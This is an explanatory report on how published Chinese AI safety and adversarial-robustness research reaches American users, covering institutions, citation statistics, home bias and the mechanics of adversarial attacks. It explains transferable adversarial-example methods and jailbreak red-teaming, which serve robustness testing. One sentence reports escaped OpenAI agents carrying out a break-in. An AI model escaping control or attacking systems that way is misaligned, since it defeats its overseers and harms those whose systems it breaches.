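# Chinese Civilian AI Safety and Robustness Research as a Source for the United States

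## What it means to share safety research by publishing it

Chinese civilian AI safety and robustness research is the work that universities, state-backed institutes and companies in China publish on how AI systems fail and how to measure and prevent those failures. Much of it appears in English, at the conferences and on the preprint servers that American researchers use. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of the models studied, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. An American graduate student or an engineer who tests AI for the United States armed forces can read a new Chinese paper on the day it appears. American policy writers have mostly worried about research flowing the other way, from Western laboratories to China, and observers now disagree about how accurate that picture still is.

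### Sharing without an agreement

De facto sharing means passing knowledge to a rival by publishing it openly, with no agreement to share. A laboratory in Shanghai that posts a paper and its code has shared both with the Pentagon, even if no one at the laboratory had the Pentagon in mind.

Rival states also exchange knowledge under treaties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over each other's territory. A treaty sets out what each party must share, and a party that withholds it is in breach. Researchers who publish their work have made no such commitment, so de facto sharing can stop without notice.

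Joint research requires people on both sides to agree on a task. Bucknall and colleagues call this collaboration and distinguish it from coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Unofficial talks are a looser form of collaboration. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li counts twelve rounds of one dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The dialogue produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. Publishing a joint paper is de facto sharing with every reader who had no part in it.

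Downloading a file that its owner posted for download is not theft, whoever the downloader works for, because theft means taking what an owner tried to keep secret. A licence may still limit what the downloader does with the file.

The nearest precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Unlike the United States in that case, researchers who publish can choose only what they share, not who receives it.

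### What there is to share

A military buyer of AI needs assurance, the testing and argument that convince an organisation a system is safe enough to use. Civilian research can help because military image recognisers and language models mostly use the same kinds of neural network as civilian ones.

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. For example, a person still sees a truck in an altered photograph, but the model labels it a boat. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each one in the worst way found within a stated limit. A model f passes on an input x with true label y if f(x + δ) = y for every alteration δ no larger than the limit ε. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an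 attack, a program that searches for a harmful one, and count the inputs that survive. The figure therefore depends on the attack. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack breaks 400 of those. Robust accuracy is 55 per cent. A better attack that breaks 500 lowers it to 45 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

An engineer testing a drone's target recogniser can run a published attack against her own model and infrared images, but the 55 per cent figure does not apply to them because it was measured on a different model and different images.

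Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Much red-teaming of language models involves jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak that works on a commercial chatbot may also work on a military assistant built from a similar model, and a tester can check whether it does in an afternoon.

A safety evaluation measures a model's harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour. It usually has a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared. SALAD-Bench, from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers toxic content, help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and psychological manipulation. A military tester can reuse such questions after removing some unsuitable ones. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) observe in *How Some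 of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese institutes also test for outputs that the government considers harmful to China's national image.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its developer usually doesn't release the training data or code. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* emphasises that people can run such models outside the developer's own app and adapt them. A military tester can therefore use one on an isolated network, inspect and retrain it, and avoid sending any record of her questions to a company. In a civilian case, Hugging Face, the American company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. It did so after more tightly restricted American models proved less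 useful for the forensic work, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Releasing a model is also irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for caution because others can retrain a released model to bypass its safeguards, and nobody can contain the copies. Irreversibility also helps testers, who can keep using a downloaded copy whatever the company or Beijing later decides.

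### Who publishes in China

Tsinghua University in Beijing has the widest reach. Its staff include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and its Institute for AI International Governance studies policy. Its engineers also publish technical work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists a security framework that Tsinghua wrote with the company Ant Group for OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Groups at Peking University, also in Beijing, and Fudan University in Shanghai work on aligning language models with human intentions and testing them for dangerous behaviour. The field was small not long ago. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) traced a substantial portion of the country's papers on the safety of the most advanced models to eleven groups.

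The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the state-run national academy and has its own research institutes. Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation, also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry and produce technical breakthroughs. But in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest rank it among the most promising Chinese partners for Western safety institutes because of SALAD-Bench, a Chinese-language test of values called FLAMES, and OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. The laboratory has since published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, along with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

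The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has tested AI products for outside clients since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks for gender bias, violent content, offences against "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights" by the model. Elmgren and Guest read the last check as a possible sign of concern about losing control of AI. They suspect that companies take part largely because a good score helps to sell a product. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes an open call in which companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results.

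TC260, a committee within China's national standards body, writes the documents that set out what developers should test for. These mix concerns familiar in the West with political ones. One technical standard covers bias, privacy violations and political control over what a model generates. An early draft also mentioned deception by AI and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the weightier national standard based on it did not. State testing is still growing. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for AI models.

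Concordia AI operates outside the state. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise in her talk *AI Policy in China*. It publishes English-language surveys of Chinese safety work, and since July 2026 it has run the second version of a platform that tests advanced models for risk, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris in February 2025, and its backers present it as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad, and that it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own in mid-2025. Members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do the testing, and Singer and colleagues say the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

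### Who gains from openness

The usual view in Washington is that openness in AI safety mostly helps China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from a research organisation with close ties to the American government, explains why. The United States "quite clearly leads" on technical safety, so it has more to give away. Safety methods also tend to make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. A test of hacking skill can also serve as training material for hacking. In a few cases, research on the inner workings of models has inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of advanced chips. And an army that trusts its AI more will use it in more dangerous places, which RAND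 compares to seatbelts and brakes letting a driver go faster.

RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

This view has some historical support. Bucknall and colleagues note that American joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. Safety policy has spread to China too. After leading AI developers pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks, a Chinese industry alliance drew up its own version, which seventeen Chinese companies signed. Singer and colleagues treat this as a case of ideas spreading without a treaty.

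The argument that the United States now gains as well starts with China's open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings writes in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* contrasts American companies, which keep even their older models closed, with China, which "apparently shares its best with everyone". The article acknowledges that China benefits too, since people who build on its technology may come to view it more favorably. Daniel Castro, an American policy analyst, made a broader case in China's state-run press, arguing in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that neither country needs to work out separately how models behave and how to stress-test them.

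Much of this second case concerns models, and a company can build a product on Qwen without learning anything about how Qwen fails. The case is stronger where Chinese authors also publish attacks, tests and repairs. RAND's reasoning then works in America's favour, because if safety methods also lead to better AI, American readers of a Chinese paper benefit too. The argument favours China only if the United States is ahead in AI. RAND asserted that lead in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its R1 model and changed many foreign estimates of Chinese AI.

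### Four conditions, and one invented paper

A Chinese result reaches American practice only if someone in China has done the work, the work is public, Americans can read and run it, and they use it. Real results often meet some of these conditions but not others. The following paper and its numbers are invented.

A group at a university in Nanjing tests whether a printed patch on a lorry's roof can hide the lorry from software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. It designs the patch against four of these programs, which detect 90 per cent of lorries without the patch and 30 per cent with it. The group finishes by retraining the programs on patched lorries, which raises detection to 75 per cent.

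In May the group posts a paper in English that describes the patch. It gives the retraining recipe only to a company that paid for part of the project, so only half of the result is public. Such gaps are hard for outsiders to see. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result tied to a specific model for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. The firm could not rule out that the companies had tested the others in private.

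An engineer in Ohio, whose firm tests surveillance drones for the Air Force, reads the Nanjing paper that week. The paper comes with its code but not its photographs, which belong to a provincial mapping office, so she can run the attack on her own pictures but cannot check the 30 per cent figure. Language, licences, missing data or the law of either country can keep a reader from checking or using a published result.

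An engineer finds that her drone's software misses two in three lorries when they carry the patch from the Nanjing paper, so she adds patched lorries to the test that every later version must pass. This is uptake, the actual use of a published result by someone else, and it is a strong form because it changes her practice. Her report is classified and her firm publishes nothing, so a citation index does not record her use. The index does record a doctoral student in Texas who cites the paper alongside sixty others and never opens the code. Citations can therefore overstate casual use and leave out military use altogether.

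### Three meanings of "two-way"

People who call the exchange two-way may mean that researchers in each country publish about as much safety work that the other can read. Volume is the easiest of the three to count, but it could be equal even if nobody read any of the work.

Equal use is a stricter standard, under which each side uses the other's results about as often. Raw citation counts can mislead because of home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country more than its share of the literature would predict. If Americans and Chinese both favour their compatriots, they will rarely cite each other, and the low counts will be weak evidence of the quality of either side's work. Use also depends on how much there is to use, so a fair comparison measures the citations each country receives from abroad relative to its share of the papers.

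Equal value means that the borrowed work makes as much difference to one side as to the other. One training method that changes how every company builds its chatbots can matter more than a hundred new question sets. Equal numbers of papers would not settle RAND's worry, which is about value, because a country that is behind may gain more from each paper it reads. Value also depends on what the borrower would have found alone, and how soon. If the Ohio engineer's colleagues would have thought of the patch by Christmas, the Nanjing paper saved them seven months.

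## Counts of papers and citations

The most detailed public counts of AI safety papers come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its Research Almanac counts English-language research by topic and country. For 2019 to 2024, it lists 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Germany is third with 2,588.

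China's total is about 57 per cent of the American one (6,772 ÷ 11,829). Between 2019 and 2024 American output rose by 66 per cent and Chinese output by 365 per cent, so the ratio of Chinese to American articles rose about 2.8-fold (4.65 ÷ 1.66). If each country had grown at a steady yearly rate, China would have published about 30 per cent as many articles as the United States in 2019 and about 85 per cent as many in 2024. Actual growth was less steady. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which summarises an earlier edition of the Almanac, reports an especially big jump in safety research worldwide in 2023. Even so, Chinese output was probably much closer to American output in 2024 than the six-year totals suggest.

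### Which articles get cited

American safety articles averaged 48.1 citations each and Chinese ones 35.5. Age accounts for some of the gap, since newer articles have had less time to be cited. Assuming steady growth in the number of articles, about 55 per cent of China's date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 40 per cent of America's.

ETO also publishes a smaller table, with 1,643 American articles and 916 Chinese ones. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it covers the most-cited 10 per cent of articles from each year. Ranking articles only against others from the same year removes most of the age problem and most of the gap. The table includes about 13.9 per cent of American safety articles and about 13.5 per cent of Chinese ones. India's output grew even faster than China's, but the table includes only about 4 per cent of its articles.

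The remaining American advantage comes from a small number of very highly cited papers. Among the most cited tenth of articles, American articles average 235.3 citations and Chinese articles 171.8. Tsinghua University has 145 articles in this group, more than any other organisation, and they average 162.9 citations. Carnegie Mellon University has 126, and they average 365.7.

A Chinese article can rank among the most-cited tenth even if only other Chinese authors cite it. ETO's tables don't separate citations by the citing author's country, so the near-equal rates are evidence about standing in the field but don't show whether Americans read the work.

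### What ETO counts as AI safety

AI safety research has no agreed boundary, so ETO wrote its own definition, which covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes work on adversarial examples, bias, explainability, alignment with human values, monitoring, and the testing of deployed systems. It excludes most work on privacy, surveys of researchers, and arguments about what fairness ought to mean. The definition is deliberately broad, so a paper on explaining a medical image classifier counts the same as one that tests whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon.

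ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of judgments agreed 75 per cent of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly keyword matches, applied them to a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the results. In the test that ETO's *Documentation* describes, 73.1 per cent of the articles the classifier tagged as safety research were safety research, and the classifier found 79.8 per cent of the safety research articles.

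These errors partly cancel. If the test rates held everywhere, the true totals would be about 92 per cent of the published ones (0.731 ÷ 0.798), and the 57 per cent ratio between China and the United States would stay the same. The true ratio would differ if the classifier made more mistakes on one country's papers, for example because Chinese authors more often used the keywords in papers about something else. ETO's accuracy figures cover all countries together, so they cannot be used to check for this.

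ETO counts an article once for every country that appears among its authors' organisations. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) instead uses fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors. A paper by four Americans, one Chinese author and one French author would count as four-sixths of a paper for the United States and one-sixth for China under fractional counting, but as a whole paper for each country under ETO's method. Americans often co-author with colleagues in China, so some of China's 6,772 articles are also among America's 11,829.

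These counts assign each author to the country of the organisation listed on the paper, so a Chinese citizen at Berkeley counts as American. Research groups are harder to assign. Concordia AI included Microsoft Research Asia and a ByteDance safety team in its list of key Chinese groups, although the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States.

In the earlier edition of the Almanac, for 2018 to 2023, American authors had 30 per cent of the world's safety articles and Chinese authors 12 per cent. In the current edition, the shares are 21 and 12 per cent. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO has since revised the data linking authors to organisations and countries, so the lower American share may not reflect a real decline, and comparisons within one edition are safer.

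The earlier edition also put safety at about 2 per cent of all AI research, and found that Chinese authors were less common in safety than in AI as a whole. By Hung's count, China's share of all AI publications rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025. He counts papers differently from ETO, so his 36 per cent and ETO's 12 per cent for safety are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide. A modest shift of Chinese researchers towards safety would put China ahead in safety articles too.

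### Adversarial machine learning

China already leads in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, which matters to anyone testing image recognisers. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced a separate page on this subject. The table compares that page with the one on AI safety.

| Topic and country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article | Articles in the most cited tenth |
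|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| AI safety, China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Adversarial machine learning, United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 854 |
| Adversarial machine learning, China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 |

China publishes about 50 per cent more articles on adversarial machine learning than the United States, and has more articles among the most cited 10 per cent. Nine of the ten most prolific organisations are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 articles, and the other is in Singapore. American articles are cited more on average, and 14 per cent of them are among the most cited 10 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of Chinese articles.

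ETO finds that American output here fell by 9 per cent over the period. Researchers may have lost interest or stopped publishing. Hung reports that deep learning specialists and researchers with the most influential work are the most likely to leave American universities for technology companies. Company research appears less often in the public indexes, so the count can fall while activity holds steady or rises. American engineers cannot read unpublished American work any more easily than unpublished Chinese work.

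The counts on the two pages are also inconsistent. ETO's definition of AI safety includes adversarial examples, so most adversarial papers should also count as safety papers. But China has 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning and only 6,772 on AI safety, so at least 2,212 of the adversarial articles lack the safety label. Some may use adversarial methods for another purpose, such as generating images, and the classifier may have missed others. A stricter or looser reading of "safety" could change China's total by thousands of articles.

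### Papers about the most advanced models

Concordia AI counts far fewer papers. Its May 2024 survey includes only papers about large general-purpose models, or about AI systems built for scientific research, to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It therefore excludes safety work on smaller models, including many robustness papers. Chinese researchers released nearly 15 qualifying papers a month in the half-year before the survey, up from an average of 6 a month over the previous seven months. These rates imply a dataset of roughly 130 papers for just over a year, while the Almanac's six-year total averages more than 1,100 Chinese safety articles a year.

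A military tester who wants to know whether a patch can fool a drone's camera has thousands of Chinese papers to search, but one worried about an advanced language model deceiving its operators had perhaps a few dozen in spring 2024. Alignment was the most popular subject among those few dozen. Concordia AI found much less work on interpreting what happens inside such models, partly because many Chinese interpretability papers study models too small for its list. The rate of 15 a month is more than two years old, and both AI models and Chinese safety work have changed a great deal since.

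The narrower field started small partly because it had little money. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, and that this limits the field more than a lack of concern about the risks. Its author estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and predicts that this will pass $1 billion next year. China has 539 billionaires by one count, so persuading one or two of them could in principle pay for a comparable field.

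Chinese law makes it difficult for an American foundation to pay a Chinese group to study a neglected safety problem. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and steers donors towards causes the state already approves of. In 2023 health received 37 per cent of donations, education 25 per cent and scientific research about 10 per cent. A second law from 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities supervise them. Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese civil society, found that many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad before that law and a similar share from Chinese sources within a few years.

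The remaining work is done mostly in universities and state-backed institutes, where safety competes with other tasks. ChinaTalk describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as the closest thing to an exception. The laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, but it also builds its own models. Researchers in such places need a supervisor or a ministry to accept their research question, whereas a graduate in the West can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither Washington nor a leading company considers important.

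ChinaTalk's figures cover philanthropy, not safety spending by the Chinese state and Chinese companies. The 365 per cent growth in the Almanac shows that someone is funding many papers. The philanthropic funding gap probably changes the mix of research. Chinese institutions have reason to support research on attacks, defences and test sets that serve a standard or a product, so American readers are likely to find more of this than speculative work.

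### Observed and expected citations

Paper counts show what research is available to Americans, and citations are the usual evidence of which papers they have read. Raw citation totals are misleading because large countries give and receive more citations. Researchers correct for this by comparing the observed number of citations with the number they would expect if nationality made no difference.

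Suppose the world publishes 1,000 papers in some field: 400 in China, 300 in the United States and 300 elsewhere. American papers receive 2,000 citations in all. If authors everywhere were equally inclined to cite American work, Chinese authors would supply 40 per cent of those citations, or 800, because they write 40 per cent of the papers. If they supply only 500, they cite American work 37.5 per cent less than expected. American authors would likewise be expected to supply 30 per cent, or 600. If they supply 900, 45 per cent of the citations to American papers are domestic, 15 percentage points more than expected.

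If country i receives C citations in total and country j writes a share s of the world's papers, the expected number of citations from j to i is C × s.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, applied a more elaborate version of this idea to nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year they generated 500 random versions of the world's network of citations. Across these versions, each country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of citations. The average of the 500 versions gave the expected number of citations for each pair of countries. They then measured how many standard deviations the real number was from the expected one. In the example above, if the standard deviation were 400, the observed 500 citations would be three-quarters of a standard deviation below the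 expected 800, since (500 − 800) ÷ 400 = −0.75.

They found that American and Chinese AI researchers cited each other and wrote papers together less than expected. Both shortfalls widened between 2000 and 2021. The raw numbers rose throughout, and since 2008 the two countries have co-authored more AI papers and cited each other more than any other pair, but citations between them grew more slowly than their research did. Two alternative ways of building the random networks gave similar results. The method compares pairs of different countries, so the shortfall means that Americans and Chinese favoured third countries over each other.

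This is good evidence that the two research communities were drifting apart. It cannot show which way knowledge moved, because Gallo and colleagues added together the citations in both directions. A total of 1,000 could mean that Chinese authors cited American papers 900 times and Americans cited Chinese papers 100 times, or that each side cited the other 500 times. The argument over whether the exchange is now two-way depends on how the citations divide between the two directions.

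The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and before China's open-weight models became popular abroad. In a related study of 1.4 million publications up to 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe international collaboration peaking between 2017 and 2021, then splitting between rival blocs from 2022. By their account, China now dominates the volume of AI publications, while the United States keeps the more influential position in the collaboration network. Because the study measures collaboration, it gives only indirect evidence about whose work researchers read.

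Knowledge can also travel through third countries. Gallo and colleagues found that Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were growing closer to both the United States and China. If a Canadian group adopts a Chinese method and an American paper then cites only the Canadian paper, the data contain no direct link between China and the United States.

### Home bias in Chinese science

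Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied citations between countries across 20 scientific fields, using 3.75 million articles from 461 leading English-language journals. They measured home bias as the share of a country's citations that come from that country, minus its share of the world's papers. Chinese papers received 57.2 per cent of their citations from China, and their home bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country. The American figures were 37.1 per cent and 15.9 points. China's home bias was 28.5 points for papers from 2000 and has grown steadily since.

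The measure already accounts for size, so size cannot explain this result. Distance and language don't explain it either, since the gap between China and other countries stayed about as large after the team controlled for both. China had the strongest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields. Its home bias in trade is among the lowest, so China does not have a general preference for domestic sources.

The team suspects the cause is the influence that senior scientists in China have over grants and promotions, which gives junior researchers a reason to cite them. The team also found that, in countries with a strong home bias, citations from within the country were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic as the cited paper.

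To correct for this, Qiu and colleagues reduce each country's home citations to the number they would expect, counting each Chinese home citation as roughly a quarter of a citation and each American one as a little over half. The correction moves China from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and lowers its average from 39.7 citations per paper to 23.0.

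A large home bias could arise because Chinese authors cite one another too much or because foreigners cite them too little, though, and the measure cannot separate the two. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), an earlier study of chemistry by the same team, suggests that foreign neglect partly explains the bias. In the raw data, Chinese chemistry papers received half as many American citations as papers from other countries. A gap of 28 per cent remained after careful controls for research quality, and only Chinese chemists with unusually deep networks in the United States overcame part of it.

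When Americans cite Chinese papers less than other papers of similar quality, they are passing over useful results. They would lose little if they ignored Chinese papers only because the papers were weak. This gap in citations therefore matters more than the rankings for judging what Americans gain from Chinese research.

None of these studies measured home bias in AI safety, but a rough calculation shows how much it could affect the comparison. If Chinese safety articles received the same share of their citations from home as Chinese science in general, about 15 of their average 35.5 citations would come from abroad. The same calculation gives about 30 of 48.1 for American articles. Chinese articles would then trail American ones by about half instead of a quarter. The real gap could well be smaller than half, because AI researchers publish mainly at international conferences and on preprint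 servers, where Chinese and American papers are listed together. Chemists rely more on journals.

None of these figures shows how often American authors cite Chinese safety papers, or how often Chinese authors cite American ones, relative to what the sizes of the two literatures would predict. ETO covers safety papers but does not give the direction of citations. Qiu and colleagues give the direction but have no figures for safety papers, and Gallo and colleagues cover AI but combine the two directions.

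Even that missing number would reveal little about use, because an index counts a reused dataset and a passing mention each as one citation. Qiu and colleagues hope that AI tools will eventually separate citations that build on earlier work from those made as a formality. Until then, finding out whether Americans use Chinese safety work requires tracing particular methods and datasets into later papers and code.

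### Work that appears only in Chinese

The Almanac covers only articles with a title or abstract in English. Chinese is the second most common language of academic publishing, after English, but Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to get the publication data, so its collection holds relatively few Chinese-language articles. The true Chinese total is therefore larger than 6,772, by an amount that people outside China cannot easily estimate. The total does include articles written in Chinese that have an English title or abstract, which Americans can find but may not be able to read.

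Because English is the common language of international science, Chinese researchers can usually read American safety work in the original, while few American engineers can read a Chinese journal. Machine translation now makes a Chinese paper readable in minutes, but finding it is harder, because a paper missing from English-language indexes doesn't come up in a search.

A small number of people translate Chinese AI documents for American readers, and they concentrate on policy. CSET publishes translations of laws, plans and standards. Its *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), for example, translates a draft national standard on the data used to train generative AI. The Chinese drafters finished the standard on 28 March 2024, and the translation is dated 7 November 2025, more than nineteen months later. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited the translation. He also maintains a public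 glossary of Chinese technical terms, and ETO (2024) describes CSET's translation manager as its sole creator. Other documents get less attention. ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), an entry in its database of AI rules, offered a machine-made English summary that no editor had yet reviewed.

Concordia AI publishes English briefs on Chinese safety policy and research about every two weeks, and Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter translates articles by Chinese writers. Both choose what they think foreign readers will care about, so they are unlikely to cover an obscure technical paper, such as one on the failures of a Chinese satellite-image classifier.

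The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a paper or institute devoted to AI *anquan* may study dangerous behaviour by models, data theft, or both. Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" when the meaning is unclear. Choosing only one word can make a data-protection laboratory look like a partner for research on losing control of AI, or make a suitable partner look like a cybersecurity laboratory.

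## Adversarial robustness experiments in Chinese universities

Paper counts put China ahead of the United States in adversarial machine learning, but they are a poor guide to what the papers contain or how well their results have held up. A few experiments from Chinese universities give a better idea. Most of them test image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

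### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training shows a model labelled pictures and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. This can produce very high clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures a model labels correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy at about 100 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as ship, dog and truck. The same kind of model can mislabel nearly all the pictures once someone alters them slightly.

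Adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015, teaches the model with altered pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as a min-max problem, one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The inner max holds the model fixed and searches for the alteration δ, no larger than the limit ε, that raises the loss most. E is the average of these worst losses over the training pictures. The outer min adjusts the parameters to lower that average. A common recipe takes ten search steps before each adjustment, so training needs roughly ten times as much computation.

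The usual limit on perturbations to CIFAR-10 images is 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and none may change by more than 8.

Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 960 of 1,000 pictures correctly, but only 20 after an attack alters every picture. Its clean accuracy is 96 per cent and its robust accuracy is 2 per cent. After adversarial training, it labels 880 correctly without the attack and 600 with it, so clean accuracy falls by 8 points and robust accuracy rises by 58. The better choice depends on how many pictures will be altered in use. If about 12 per cent are altered, both versions label roughly 85 per cent correctly overall. If fewer are altered, the ordinary version makes fewer mistakes, although a buyer may still prefer the adversarially trained one if the altered pictures are the ones that matter.

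### Test inputs that carry over to unseen models

To search directly for the worst alteration to a picture, a tester needs the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to raise the loss fastest. Computing it requires the model's parameters. A tester who lacks them can build altered pictures on a model she does have and try them on the target model. These pictures often fool the target model too, but the methods for making them in 2017 had a weakness.

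In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues at Tsinghua tested whether pictures altered to fool one image classifier also fool others. They used 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset that all seven of their test models labelled correctly, and changed colour values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Pictures altered in a single large step using the classifier Inception v3 fooled that model 72.3 per cent of the time, and pictures altered in ten smaller steps fooled it 100 per cent of the time. On Inception v4, which was not used to make the pictures, the ten-step method was less effective than the single step, succeeding 22.8 per cent of the time compared with 28.2 per cent.

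Their explanation is that classifiers trained on similar photographs draw similar boundaries between categories, but each also has small regions where it alone makes mistakes. A search that always follows the latest gradient can easily end up in one of these regions. The resulting picture fools that model, but other models label it correctly.

The Tsinghua team added momentum, an old technique from ordinary model training. The search keeps a running total of gradients, g, and moves the picture according to that total:

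g ← μ·g + ∇L ÷ ‖∇L‖

x ← x + α·sign(g)

The first line divides the new gradient, ∇L, by its size, so that no single step swamps the others, and adds it to the running total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The team got the best results on unseen models with μ at about 1, which keeps all of it. The second line moves every colour value up or down by a small amount α, depending on the sign of its total.

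If the gradients for one colour value over three steps are +5, +3 and −2, a search without momentum raises the value twice and then lowers it. With momentum, the search follows the running total of the gradients, which is 5, 8 and then 6, so it raises the value all three times. The −2 may reflect a quirk of this model, while the direction of most steps is more likely to reflect something other models share.

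With momentum, the pictures built on Inception v3 still fooled that model every time, and they fooled Inception v4 48.8 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate without momentum. Pictures built on three models at once fooled a fourth, unseen model 87.9 per cent of the time with momentum and 72.1 per cent without it. Adversarially trained models were harder to fool, and pictures built on six models fooled an unseen seventh of this kind between 23 and 40 per cent of the time.

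Dong and colleagues checked their explanation by measuring how closely successive changes to the picture pointed in the same direction, and found that momentum made the changes steadier. They also noted that steadier changes add up to a larger alteration, which may help by itself. Their experiments do not separate the effect of steadiness from the effect of the larger alteration.

### The 2017 contest

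In 2017, researchers at Google Brain ran a public contest on adversarial attacks and defences for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explain that researchers who test their own defence may miss the test that would break it. A contest gives other teams a reason to look for that test.

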